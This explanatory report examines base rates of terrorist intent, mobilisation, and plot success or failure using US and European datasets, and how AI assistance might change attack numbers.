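# How often low-skill attackers try and fail, and what AI assistance changes

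## What counts as an attempt, a failure and a low-skill attacker?

Research on terrorism has mostly worked from lists of attacks. The best known, the Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland, held nearly 157,000 attacks when Martha Crenshaw and Gary LaFree used it for *Countering Terrorism* (Brookings, 2016). Over the past two decades, a smaller group of researchers has also collected plots, which are attacks that somebody began to prepare, including those stopped by police, relatives or the plotter's own mistakes. These records let researchers study how often people who want to commit violence actually try, and what gets in their way. The same questions matter for artificial intelligence, because a chatbot can offer technical help to people with no training. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, from the EU police agency Europol, lists preliminary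 research for attacks among extremists' uses of AI in 2025. Whether such help leads to more attacks depends on what was holding the would-be attackers back.

Violent intent is far more common than violence. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a study of American extremists, cites an estimate by the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko that millions of people may sympathise with a terrorist organisation's cause but only one in a thousand will act on it. The estimate is a round number, and sympathising with a cause is very different from wanting to kill for it. But FBI investigations show a gap too. More than 3,000 terrorism investigations were open when the study was written, and many would never lead to any preparation for an attack. A yearly count of attacks leaves out the people who never act, who are the majority, and many others whom the authorities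 stop. A country with ten attacks a year might contain twenty people willing to attack or twenty thousand, so the count alone can't show how many more would try if attacking were easier.

### Base rates and the chain from intent to harm

A base rate is how often something happens in a defined group over a defined time, before anyone knows anything about the particular case. It is calculated by dividing the number of events of interest by the total number of past cases in the group, which is called the reference class.

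An invented example shows how much the success rate depends on who is counted as attempting an attack. Suppose that in one country, in one year, 10,000 people say they want to carry out an attack, and 100 of them take a practical step toward one. Police, informants or relatives stop 60 of the 100, and another 10 give up or botch the attempt. The remaining 30 use a weapon, and 12 of those achieve their goal. If success means using a weapon, the success rate is 0.3% among people who said they wanted to attack, 30% among those who took a step, and 75% among the 40 whom nobody stopped. If success means achieving the goal, the rate among those who took a step is only 12%.

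The example has five stages: intent, mobilisation, plot, weapon used and goal reached. Mobilisation is the move from violent intent to taking steps toward an attack. A plot is an intended attack for which someone has taken at least one such step, such as trying to get a weapon or watching a target. If a person states a wish to attack but never mobilises, researchers call it a nebulous threat.

The early stages are the hardest to count. Jensen and colleagues compared plotters with people who had made nebulous threats. Of the 1,313 people in the comparison, 132 had made such threats. They were included because prosecutors had charged them over those threats, so the figures don't show what share of people who threaten violence go on to prepare it. Someone who said the same thing to a friend who kept quiet, or who told no one, left no record.

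Real failure rates, like the invented ones above, depend on what is counted. PIRUS-Plots, Jensen and colleagues' dataset, covers 1,201 premeditated property crimes and violent plots in the United States between 1990 and 2021. The plotters used a weapon in 42.8% of them, so 57% failed by that measure. They reached their tactical goal in just over 30%, so about 70% failed by that stricter measure, which is the figure in the study's summary. Excluding the half that police stopped during planning, only about one in six of the remaining plotters failed to get a weapon to work. All three rates are correct, but quoting one without its denominator can make terrorists look incompetent or formidable.

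### How the main datasets classify outcomes

In this literature, a foiled plot is one that somebody else stopped, whether police, an informant, a relative or a stranger. A failed plot collapsed because the plotter made a mistake, had faulty equipment or changed their mind. In a completed plot, the plotter carried the planned actions through to the last stage, whatever their effect. "Successful" can mean either that the attacker used a weapon or that they got the intended result.

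Researchers use these terms differently. START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research consortium, produced three of the datasets below and does not apply the same rule to all of them. PIRUS-Plots covers the longest period. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers a single ideology. T2V, the newest, includes violence with no political motive, and its rules are in the *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2026).

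| Dataset | Reference class | Entry condition | Meaning of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIRUS-Plots (Jensen and colleagues) | Ideological plots and crimes in the US, 1990–2021 | At least one practical step, and an arrest, charge or conviction | Weapon used; separately, goal reached |
| Jihadist plots (START) | Jihadist plots against the US, 1993–2017 | A plot to use violence, sometimes at the stage of stated intent | Planned physical action achieved, whatever the death toll |
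| T2V (START) | US terrorism, planned hate crime, school, workplace and mass violence, from 2023 | For foiled plots, an identified target and at least one step | Weapon used; for assassinations, death of the target |
| EU annual report (Europol) | Terrorist attacks in EU member states | Classification as terrorism under national law | No separate measure; "completed" instead |

A dataset's success rate depends partly on what qualifies as a plot. Of the 114 jihadist plots whose progress START could determine, 14 never got beyond communicating intent. Such cases would probably not qualify under the rules of PIRUS-Plots or T2V. Including them raises the number of stopped plots and lowers the success rate, without any change in the attackers' ability.

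Petter Nesser, who has catalogued European jihadism for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment since 2003, described a more graded approach in a keynote published by the University of Oslo. He looks for evidence of jihadist intention, a target and material preparation. He counts a plot as a firm case if there is good evidence of all three and as a weaker case if there is good evidence of two, and he excludes it if all three are in doubt. Each step requires judgement, because early reports often come from leaks and a case can look quite different by the time of the trial.

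Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the dataset and the measure. In PIRUS-Plots, a man who sets out to kill a crowd and wounds one person succeeds by the weapon measure, because he used a weapon, but fails by the goal measure, which requires at least four people killed or injured. A gunman who fires at a politician and misses also succeeds by the weapon measure, but T2V would not count him as a success because it makes an exception for assassinations.

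The distinction between foiled and failed plots is also unclear. Jensen and colleagues draw it in two ways in the same study. When they describe their variables, they count a plotter who decides to abandon the attack as a failure. When they describe their results, a failed attack is one in which the plotter tried to use a weapon and could not, and a foiled plot is one that law enforcement disrupted before that point. Someone who buys a weapon, changes their mind and tells nobody fits the first definition of failure but neither category in the second. Nesser uses "foiled" for any plot that ends before the attempt, including because of the plotter's mistakes or change of heart. These differences make it harder to tell whether lack of skill or good policing stops attackers, and Nesser's figures cannot be compared with the American ones without recoding the cases.

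START's study of jihadist plots codes completed, successful, failed and foiled independently, so a plot can count as both successful and foiled if one part succeeds and police stop another. Of the 121 plots, 15 were wholly successful and another 10 were partly successful. The success rate is 12% if only the wholly successful plots count and 21% if the partly successful ones are included.

Police stings are also hard to classify. In some of the American jihadist plots, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to set off what he thought was a bomb. The suspect carried out every step he had planned, even though the plot was foiled from the start. We can tell that he was willing to attack, but not whether he could have found a working weapon on his own, so these plots need to be treated separately when estimating a base rate for unaided attackers.

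Europol counts an act as a terrorist attack only if a member state classifies it as terrorism under its own law. Of the 45 attacks it reported for 2025, 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and 3 failed. Europol describes violent extremist incidents in the text but leaves them out of the totals. A year's total can also include attacks from earlier years. The 2023 total of 120 includes 70 separatist attacks reported by France, 26 of which took place in 2021 and 2022, according to a footnote. Without those 26, the number of attacks fell from 94 in 2023 to 58 in 2024.

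These choices can change research findings. According to *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023), counting only launched attacks would miss 58.2% of jihadist attack activity in Western Europe. In *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*, Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) call this loss "plot attrition" and show that common statistical designs for predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a country's security services did not remove the problem.

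Even two datasets with nearly the same rule for success may not be comparable. According to START, attackers used a weapon in 52.8% of T2V incidents between January 2023 and October 2024, ten percentage points above the PIRUS-Plots figure. But T2V includes school and workplace attacks and other violence without an ideology, it covers different years, and its plotters may have drawn less attention from counterterrorism police. These differences could explain the higher rate even if attackers have not become more competent.

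### What "low-skill" means

A low-skill actor is a person or small group without specialist training, organisational backing or much money. None of the datasets above has a variable for skill level. T2V's 62 variables include the number and age of the perpetrators, the target, the weapon and the criminal charges, but none concerns skill or training. Researchers have to infer skill from other facts, chiefly group size, weapon type and any record of training, and each of these proxies is unreliable for a different reason.

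Group size is the easiest to record. A lone actor is someone who plans and acts without direction or direct help from others, but is not necessarily an amateur. Some people who act alone are well trained. Of the individuals Jensen and colleagues compared, 17% had military experience. A person charged alone also may not have acted alone. Two thirds of the jihadist plots in START's study involved a single perpetrator, but only 14% were the work of someone with no outside guidance and no face-to-face contact with supposed fellow believers. Informants were present in nearly 40% of the PIRUS-Plots cases from 2011 to 2021.

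Weapon type is a slightly better indicator of skill, since making a bomb takes more skill than using a knife. Europol writes that low-complexity attacks "may reflect" limited experience or the lack of a supporting network. That caution is warranted, since a capable attacker may pick a simple weapon because it is reliable and attracts no notice. In the United States, as Jensen and colleagues point out, many plotters who choose firearms already own them. Their choice then reflects what they had available.

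Training should be the most direct evidence of skill, and PIRUS-Plots has variables for weapons training and for the acquisition of expertise. But its coders enter "no" only when a source confirms the absence, and otherwise mark the information as missing. Newspapers and courts have reason to mention that a defendant attended a training camp, but little reason to mention that a defendant never did. Low skill therefore tends to show up as missing data, which can also result from poor reporting. The best available reference class for low-skill attackers is small groups with simple weapons and no known training or sponsor. This class is rough, because some of these attackers will be more capable than they look.

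### Bottlenecks and uplift

A bottleneck is a step at which many would-be attackers stop, fail or get caught. Five of them matter most for the question of AI:

- Knowledge: understanding what an attack requires and being able to do it correctly.
- Materials: getting hold of a weapon or its components.
- Coordination: finding accomplices, dividing the work and keeping to a plan.
- Secrecy: avoiding notice, including through leakage, a plotter's disclosure of intent to others before the attack.
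- Nerve: staying willing to go through with it.

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a person's chance of achieving a given aim, or P(success with AI) − P(success without AI). The person without AI still has search engines and online manuals, so evidence that a plotter consulted a chatbot doesn't show whether there was uplift. Uplift can also be negative, because a tool that gives a plotter knowledge may also expose them. In Belgium in September 2025, according to Europol, internet searches led to the detection of two young men who wanted to make explosives.

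The number of attacks is roughly the number of people with intent, times the share who mobilise, times the share of plots that end with a weapon used. In the invented country above, that is 10,000 × 1% × 30%, or 30 attacks. If AI raised the last share from 30% to 40%, there would be 40. If it left that share alone but persuaded another 1% of the 10,000 that an attack was within their reach, there would be 60. These newcomers might well be less determined or less able than those who would have tried anyway, and if only one in ten of them used a weapon, the total would be 40 again. Plot datasets provide some evidence about the share of plots that end with a weapon used, but very little about the share of people who mobilise, because people who never took a step are mostly missing from them.

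## How many people with violent intent ever start an attack?

### What the one-in-a-thousand estimate rests on

McCauley and Moskalenko's estimate that one sympathiser in a thousand acts is a rounded figure based on comparing opinion polls with arrest records. *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists* (2014) gives a version of the calculation. In July 2005, just after the London Underground bombings, the polling firm ICM asked 500 British Muslims whether further suicide attacks in the UK by British bombers would be justified. Five percent said yes, equivalent to about 50,000 of Britain's roughly one million Muslim adults. British police had made only several hundred terrorism-related arrests since September 2001. Similarly, in Pew Research Center polls from 2007 and 2011, about 8% of US Muslims, or some 80,000 adults, said violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes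 justified, compared with hundreds of arrests.

The ratio in that article is one in a hundred, ten times the better-known figure, most likely because the denominators differ. One in a hundred refers to people who call attacks justified, while one in a thousand refers to people who sympathise with the cause. In a 2004 ICM poll, 80% of British Muslims thought the war on terrorism was a war on Islam, which McCauley and Moskalenko treat as the mildest level of agreement with the jihadist account of the world. That would be 800,000 people, so several hundred arrests would amount to one in a thousand or fewer. For people with violent intent, one in a hundred is the more relevant figure.

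Even that ratio is uncertain. Five percent of 500 is 25 people, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. Polls also tend to overstate rare opinions. If true support were 3%, and 2% of opponents were counted as supporters because they misheard the question or answered carelessly, the poll would show nearly 5%. Some supporters will hide their views from a telephone interviewer, but there are far fewer supporters than opponents to miscount. Pew's question also didn't specify where the violence took place or who committed it, so a respondent thinking of a foreign war might have answered "sometimes". Neither firm asked whether respondents would take part.

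The arrests are no better as a measure of attempted attacks, since many terrorism charges concern money, travel or other support. For *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, examined a database of 846 defendants in US federal terrorism cases. Jihadist ideas motivated 55% of the cases, but he could link only 26 to plans to attack Americans. The British arrests also built up over about twelve years, while a poll captures one moment. If "several hundred" means 500, British police arrested about 42 people a year, or one a year for every 1,200 people who called attacks justified.

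Some people who act were not sympathisers beforehand. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) lists people who joined militant groups for love, status, excitement or personal revenge, and adopted the ideology later if at all. The article estimates that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. It compares this with other extreme behaviour: about 45% of American college students report having had suicidal thoughts and 5% ever attempt suicide, while as many as 91% reported homicidal thoughts in one survey. Research outside terrorism therefore supports the general point that violent thoughts rarely lead to violence, but not the exact ratio.

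### Caseloads and the 640 "disrupted plots"

Police files should be closer to violent intent than polls, because somebody usually has to say or do something before an agency opens one. In September 2025 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bureau had 3,500 international and 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations (Phillips 2025, *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated*). The best recent count of attacks is *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that tracks extremism. It found 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, which is about one attack for every 130 open investigations.

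The gap looks wider for violence inspired by foreign groups. According to a passage published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, apparently in 2023, people influenced by or in contact with such groups have carried out 40 attacks in the United States since 2010, or about three a year. The FBI had more than 1,000 international terrorism investigations open in 2021.

Neither comparison measures the share of people with violent intent who start an attack, because some attackers never had a file, and some files concern people who send money abroad and have no wish to hurt anyone themselves. The caseload also depends on how hard the police look. International cases rose from over 1,000 in 2021 to 3,500 in 2025, but the number of Americans willing to kill for a foreign group probably did not more than triple. Domestic cases fell from over 2,000 to 1,700, yet according to Truthout,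 Patel testified that he was overseeing a 300% increase in domestic terrorism investigations. If both are true, the figures must measure different things, perhaps new cases and all open cases. In September 2025 President Trump ordered the FBI to coordinate a national strategy against organised political violence, and the bureau has since asked Congress for 328 counterterrorism positions, according to the *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026). More agents would open more cases even if no more people had violent intent.

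British figures have the same problem. Kaplan cites a 2007 BBC report that MI5, the UK's domestic security service, was watching 2,000 terror suspects, but objects that such numbers depend on how much surveillance is done and include many false positives. British police made only several hundred terrorism-related arrests in the twelve years after September 2001, and it is unknown how many of the 2,000 wanted to attack anyone.

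Patel testified that the FBI made 640 "counterterrorism disruptions" in 2025, alongside 700 counterterrorism arrests, according to Columbia Gorge News. The 640 is the FBI's most quoted figure for the year, and it is often reported as a count of plots, as in the headline *FBI says US disrupted 640 terror plots last year as threats intensify* (2026). A disruption is a much looser category than a plot. The Justice Department's definition, which The Intercept quoted in *FBI Won't Explain Its Bizarre New Way of Measuring Its Success* (2016), covers any direct action that interrupts or inhibits a "threat actor", including an arrest, damage to the person's capabilities or a seizure of assets, which could mean freezing one suspect's bank account.

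Disruptions can far outnumber foiled attacks, as earlier totals show. The FBI reported 440 disruptions in the 2015 fiscal year, against a target of 125. The Washington Post counted about 60 terrorism-related arrests in 2015, and a Homeland Security document obtained by The Intercept listed a single foiled attack from January 2014 to September 2015. For 2025, Zoschak and Keneally found 35 disrupted plots, compared with the 640 disruptions. Their count relies on public sources and will miss cases the FBI handled quietly, but it seems unlikely to have missed 600 real plots.

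Patel went further in September 2026, telling lawmakers that the FBI had stopped 1,100 people from carrying out terrorist attacks in 18 months, according to IANS's *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers* (2026). At the 2025 rate, 18 months would produce 960 disruptions, so the 1,100 may well be the same running count of disruptions. Over roughly the same period, the FBI arrested at least 16 people in the United States for allegedly plotting, or supporting plots, to kill Americans for al-Qaeda or ISIS, officials told ABC News for *Top FBI official warns 9/11 is still inspiring terrorists inside America* (2026). The 16 exclude every other ideology. Still, treating 1,100 as the number of would-be attackers would make the base rate far too high and wrongly suggest that the police catch nearly everyone.

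### How many plots are under way at once

Kaplan took a different route and avoided suspects altogether. He wanted to know how many jihadist plots against the United States were in progress at any moment, and reasoned that this depends on how often plots begin and how long they last. A hospital works the same way: ten admissions a day and a three-day average stay will fill about thirty beds. Queueing theorists call the relationship Little's Law:

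number active = new plots per year × mean duration in years

He found 35 plots with specific plans to attack Americans that ended between 11 September 2001 and 30 June 2011. Seven ended in an attack or attempt and 28 in arrests. Court papers rarely give the day a plot began, so he set the earliest and latest plausible start dates for the 30 plots where he could. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, for example, the group trained with firearms in January 2006, scouted the base that August and was arrested in May 2007, so the plot lasted between 269 and 489 days. He then fitted a statistical distribution to all 30, treating each plot as two phases of equal average length, one for choosing a target and method and one for preparing and carrying out the attack. He also corrected for plots missed because their length or timing kept them from ending within the study period.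 The mean duration was 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days. An estimate that assumed no particular shape for the distribution gave a mean of 268 days.

Thirty plots in 9.8 years is 3.06 a year. Multiplying that by 0.74 years gives 2.26 plots active at a time. Including the five plots without start dates raises this to 2.64, which Kaplan rounds to three. As a check, he used the start and end dates to estimate directly how many of the 30 plots were active each day, and for the first eight years the total stayed around 2.26.

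Rearranging the formula to divide three active plots by 0.74 years gives about four new plots a year, or 3.6 using the unrounded 2.64. This is not independent evidence of how often people start plotting, because Kaplan calculated the number of active plots from the same rate, 35 plots over 9.8 years. Based on the Pew estimate of 80,000 US Muslims who said violence was at least sometimes justified, 3.6 plots a year is one a year for every 22,000 of them. This slightly overstates the rate among US Muslims, because some of the plotters, such as the shoe bomber Richard Reid, came from abroad.

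The rate has also varied since then. The Heritage Foundation (2019), a conservative think tank with its own list and criteria, counted 13 plots or attacks in 2016, when ISIS was near its peak, and four in 2018. An average of three or four a year fairly describes one decade and one ideology, but it is a poor forecast for any particular year.

Kaplan's method leaves out plots that people abandon on their own, and there could be many of these without adding much to the number active at any time. If, for every plot ending in an attack or an arrest, nine others began and were abandoned after a month, there would be 36 new plots a year instead of 3.6, but the abandoned ones would add fewer than three to the number under way at any time. Nobody knows the real multiple, because people who drop out rarely appear in court records. If many do, the share of people with violent intent who take a first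 step is much higher than any published ratio implies, and the share of plots that advance beyond the early stages is much lower.

### Who mobilises

Most studies of terrorists look only at people who committed crimes, so they can't show how those people differed from others who held the same views but committed no crimes. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one exception, a 2010 study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King that compared 58 convicted "homegrown" terrorists from Europe and Canada with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. Both groups felt excluded and distrusted their governments. The radicals were more likely to have been to university, had jobs and joined political protests, while peer pressure and a code of honour that rewarded violence were common among the terrorists.

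PIRUS-Plots offers a larger comparison group, the 132 people who made nebulous threats. They are about the closest match in the American data to people who stated an intent but took no further steps. Jensen and colleagues found that people who radicalised as part of a clique, a small, close group, were 5.5 times as likely to mobilise to violence as to make only nebulous threats. Younger people were also more likely to mobilise. White supremacists and jihadists tended toward violence, and far-left extremists toward property crime and other non-violent offences. People with a military background were nearly 2.5 times as likely to mobilise to a mass-casualty crime as to a non-violent one.

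The 5.5 figure comes from logistic regression, a method that compares odds, so it almost certainly means that clique members had 5.5 times the odds of mobilising. They could hardly have been 5.5 times as likely to mobilise, because about nine in ten people in the comparison had done so. In a population where mobilisation is rare, the two measures are nearly the same. If 1% of isolated people with violent intent took a step toward an attack, about 5% of clique members with violent intent would, and the rest would still do nothing.

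Part of the association may come from the definitions. Recruiting accomplices is one of the steps that turn a threat into a plot under the PIRUS-Plots rules, so a person with willing friends can qualify more easily. People arrested only for threats will often have made them alone, for instance by posting them online. But the finding also fits with what McCauley and Moskalenko say about why people take risks for a cause. American soldiers in the Second World War told researchers that loyalty to their comrades mattered more in combat than pay, medals or the cause itself, and a clique can motivate its members in the same way.

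The clique result seems to conflict with another from Jensen and colleagues, that lone offenders were more than twice as likely to mobilise to mass-casualty crimes. But the clique result concerns whether a person gets beyond threats, and the lone-offender result appears to concern the kind of crime that follows. Being in a clique may help people start an attack, while those who start alone more often aim for mass casualties.

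Would-be attackers can also find company online. Zoschak and Keneally attribute 16 of the 74 incidents in 2025 to what they call subcultures of nihilistic violence, online communities that prize violence for its own sake. Some suspects wanted to impress or join one such network, known as 764. Police in Wisconsin arrested a 12-year-old over a series of arsons that he believed would earn him membership of one of its subgroups. The researchers found no clear ideology in another 32 incidents. For cases like these there is no group of sympathisers to poll, so the one-in-a-thousand approach has no denominator.

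McCauley and Moskalenko suspect that means and opportunity explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, who spent months posting jihadist material online and did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out the suicide bombing of the CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan. One atypical case can't settle the question. But if they are right, some people who now only talk would go further with access to a weapon, a target or a plan.

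## How often do terrorist plots fail, and at what stage?

The evidence is better for plots in which somebody took a practical step toward an attack, because those steps leave witnesses, purchase records and court papers. PIRUS-Plots is the fullest American record of such plots. Plotters used a weapon in 42.8% of its 1,201 cases and reached their goal in just over 30%. Police stopped about half of the plots, and just over 8% failed because of an error or a faulty weapon.

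### American outcomes by plot type and decade

These averages combine very different crimes. Jensen and colleagues divide the cases into 243 property crimes, whose perpetrators took care not to hurt anyone, 284 low-casualty plots, which aimed to harm fewer than four people, and 674 mass-casualty plots, which aimed to harm four or more. The first three columns of the table add up to about 100%. The plots that reached their goal are also counted among those in which someone used a weapon.

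| Plots | Foiled | Failed | Weapon used | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crimes | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Low-casualty | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| Mass-casualty | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| All types, 1990–2000 | 40.7% | 5.1% | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| All types, 2001–2010 | 42.3% | 16.2% | 41.6% | 25.1% |
| All types, 2011–2021 | 55.7% | 5.8% | 38.5% | 25.4% |

Property crimes succeeded about three times in four by either measure, since someone who sets fire to an empty building usually intended nothing more. Of every 100 mass-casualty plots, police stopped 64, and 8 failed through error or a faulty weapon. In another 19, the attacker used a weapon but killed or injured fewer than four people. In the remaining 9, the attacker killed or injured four or more.

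The mass-casualty figures depend partly on guesses about intent. When an attack hurts fewer than four people, or never happens, the coders infer the intended number of victims from the plotter's statements, target and weapon. Someone who boasts to an informant about killing dozens can count as a mass-casualty plotter without coming close to hurting anybody. Such cases raise the foiled share in that row.

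The share of plots that reached their goal fell by almost half between the first period and the last. Jensen and colleagues attribute the drop to extremists moving from property crime to mass-casualty plots and to the growth of federal counterterrorism. The FBI had 35 joint terrorism task forces before the September 11 attacks, more than 100 by 2005 and more than 200 when the study appeared.

Their figures suggest that the first reason matters more. Excluding financial crimes, property crimes made up 40% of plots in 1990–2000 and 12% in 2011–2021, while mass-casualty plots rose from 40% to 65%. If each type had kept the same success rate throughout, this shift alone would have cut the share of plots that reached their goal from 43% to 26%. The share actually fell from 48% to 25%, so the change in the kinds of plot accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall. Better policing may explain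 much of the rest. It may also have lowered the success rate of mass-casualty plots throughout the later decades, but that would not show up in this calculation.

The 70% failure rate in the study's summary matches the share of these cases that missed their goal, but it probably comes from a separate analysis of only violent plots, whose results appear next to it. In that analysis of 1,532 records, 70% never used a weapon and 81% missed their goal. Each record seems to describe one plotter, so a plot with five members would count five times.

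### When the authorities find out

START's study of 121 jihadist plots has better information on timing. For 114 of them, START could establish both when somebody discovered the plot and how far it got. Police, relatives or members of the public wholly or partly foiled 82% of the 121 plots. Fifteen succeeded completely, and six failed completely through the plotters' own doing.

| Stage | Plots discovered at this stage | Plots that got no further |
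|---|---|---|
| Communicating intent | 61 | 14 |
| Acquiring capability | 13 | 30 |
| Practice and training | 1 | 2 |
| Plan laid out | 6 | 26 |
| Implementation | 30 | 42 |
| After the fact | 3 | – |

In 61 cases, more than half, the plot came to light while the plotters were still telling others what they wanted to do. The authorities halted 13 of these at once and another 21 while the plotters were trying to get weapons or other means. They let 14 run until the plotters had a full plan, probably to collect enough evidence for a prosecution, and 12 run to the final stage, most of which were stings.

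Only 30 of the 42 plots that reached the final stage got there unnoticed. START counts 25 plots with at least some success. If all 25 were among those 30, five in six of the unnoticed plots had some success. START doesn't publish how many were, so this is approximate, but it matches the rate of weapon use among plotters in PIRUS-Plots whom nobody stopped.

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011), a third collection, lists 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans at home and abroad between 1987 and 2010. Outsiders stopped 128 of them, 15 failed in the attempt and the plotters called off nine. Dahl could not establish why the other 24 failed. The list leaves out successful attacks, so it can't give a success rate, but it does show what ended most of the unsuccessful plots. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders stopped. Intercepted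 communications helped stop 11, and chance encounters with police helped stop eight.

Researchers disagree about how police usually learn of plots. According to START, surveillance was the main means of foiling 36% of jihadist plots, informants 29%, and tips from the community or family 17%. Jensen and colleagues found that surveillance seldom brought a plot to police attention. In their data, community members alerted police to 33% of the foiled mass-casualty plots, and informants or undercover agents to 25%.

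Some of the disagreement must come from differences in the cases studied, since police watched jihadists more closely than other extremists after 2001. Some probably comes from coding, because one plot can involve a tip, an informant and surveillance in turn. In January 2006 the men behind the Fort Dix plot asked an electronics shop to copy a video of their weapons training onto a DVD. An employee saw them firing what he took to be automatic rifles and told his managers and the police the next day. The FBI then hired an informant, who befriended the men and recorded more than 100 hours of conversation, and agents watched the group for 15 months. A coder recording how police first heard of the plot would list the tip, while one recording what stopped it might list the informant.

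The PIRUS-Plots data fit this sequence. Informants or undercover agents helped foil 316 plots, roughly half of all foiled plots, but gave police the first warning in only about a quarter of the mass-casualty cases. Dahl also found that authorities often placed an informant in a group after somebody outside it had reported something odd.

### European outcomes

Europol's figures look similar at first. Attackers completed 49% of the attacks reported for 2025. The counts for the two earlier years come from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) and *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (TE-SAT) 2024* (2024).

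| Year | Attacks | Completed | Foiled | Failed | Completed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 120 | 98 | 13 | 9 | 82% |
| 2024 | 58 | 34 | 19 | 5 | 59% |
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 20 | 3 | 49% |

The 2023 total includes 70 French separatist attacks, all of them completed. Without separatist attacks, the completed share was 56% in 2023, 56% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. With about 50 attacks a year, a drop of that size could easily be chance, so these figures are not good evidence that European attackers are becoming less capable or the police more effective.

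Late reporting can also change a year's result. Europol first listed 15 attacks for 2021, four of them completed, according to Professional Security's *Europol terror report*. France later reported four separatist attacks from that year, all completed, which raises the completed share from 27% to 42%.

Outcomes also differ greatly by ideology. From 2023 to 2025, EU states reported 62 jihadist attacks, of which the police or others foiled 42 and the attackers completed 20. None was recorded as failed, perhaps because little can go wrong with a knife, the most common weapon in 2025. In the same period, left-wing and anarchist attackers completed 51 of their 65 attacks and failed in 13, and the authorities foiled only one. These attackers mostly damage buildings and vehicles, and police seem to hear of their plans far less often than of jihadist plans.

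The European and American ratios aren't comparable, even though 49% and 42.8% look close. One reason is that EU countries seem to differ in what they report as a foiled attack. France and Austria supplied 17 of the EU's 20 foiled attacks in 2025. Germany reported four completed attacks and no foiled ones, although in April its police arrested a man on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence after he had allegedly trained with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Across the EU, police arrested 53 people for preparing jihadist attacks, but member states reported only 15 such attacks as foiled. Some of the 53 will have plotted together. Others probably faced charges of preparation without their country recording a foiled attack, whereas PIRUS-Plots would count a case if there was an arrest and one practical step toward a terrorist crime.

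Unsolved attacks create a gap in the opposite direction. Europol counts an attack whether or not anyone knows who did it, but PIRUS-Plots starts from named individuals, so it leaves out unsolved arsons. Left-wing and anarchist attackers carried out 12 attacks in the EU in 2025, but police made only five arrests for committing such attacks. Under the American rules, several of those attacks might not have been included. Leaving out unsolved attacks lowers the American success rate, most of all for property crime, because attackers who get away are by definition successful.

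### What stings and unreported failures do to the figures

In a sting, the police help to create the evidence that a plot exists. A man who has only talked, and would otherwise have done nothing, may be counted as a foiled plotter because he accepted a weapon from an undercover officer. Critics cited by Jensen and colleagues also argue that the FBI has used informants disproportionately against minority communities. Their data give this some support, since 41.8% of the 316 plots that informants or undercover agents helped to foil were jihadist.

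An extreme test of how much this matters is to remove all 316 plots. Plotters used a weapon in 58% of the remaining 885, up from 42.8% of the full set. The foiled share falls from about half to about 31%, and the failed share rises to 11%, so foiled plots would still outnumber failed ones by nearly three to one. A similar test on START's figures removes all 61 plots discovered when the plotters communicated their intent, which leaves 60. At most 42% of those had any success, compared with 21% of the full set.

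Both tests overcorrect, because many of the plotters they removed were serious. The Fort Dix group had trained with firearms before the informant met them, although two of the men were arrested when they tried to buy automatic rifles at his apartment. A jury convicted five of the six men of conspiring to kill military personnel. Defence lawyers often argue entrapment in such cases, but a sting works only if the target keeps agreeing to take part. By the weapon measure, the true success rate for plots that developed without police help probably lies between 42.8% and 58%, and narrowing that range would require reviewing the cases one by one.

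Even when no sting operation was involved, it can be unclear whether a foiled plot was really a plot. One of Dahl's three case studies of foiled plots is the Lackawanna Six, a group from near Buffalo who attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan in 2001. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack, and the men pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. But they had trained with weapons and explosives, their recruiter had links to al-Qaeda's leaders, and a man who had travelled with them told one of the group that he wanted to die a martyr. Whether that counts as a plot depends on the definition, and official announcements tend to use a broad one. Dahl cites a 2006 New York University study which found that the vast majority of cases first announced as terrorism turned out in court to have no link to it.

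Plotters who quietly drop out seldom end up in court or in a dataset, so the figures undercount this kind of failure. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters called off, and notes that such cases are rare, or at least rarely known about. One of the nine involved Saajid Badat, who was supposed to bomb an airliner at the same time as the shoe bomber Richard Reid but backed out. British police arrested him only later.

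PIRUS-Plots may be missing many failed plots. It contains about 590 foiled plots and 100 failed ones, so the two groups would be equal if roughly 490 failures had gone unrecorded. That is about 15 a year across the United States over 32 years, which is quite possible. Including them would lower the weapon-use rate from 42.8% to about 30%.

But the missing failures are mostly plots that ended before anyone noticed them, because the plotter lost his nerve, ran out of money or never found what he needed. A bomb that fails to go off at its target tends to attract attention, and someone who opens fire and misses will be noticed. The finding that police foil more plots than attackers botch is therefore fairly secure, but we don't know whether police foil more plots than plotters quietly abandon. Some foiled plots are missing too, because intelligence agencies keep them secret. In 2005 the White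 House published a list of ten disrupted al-Qaeda plots, and when Dahl wrote, the public still knew little about several of them.

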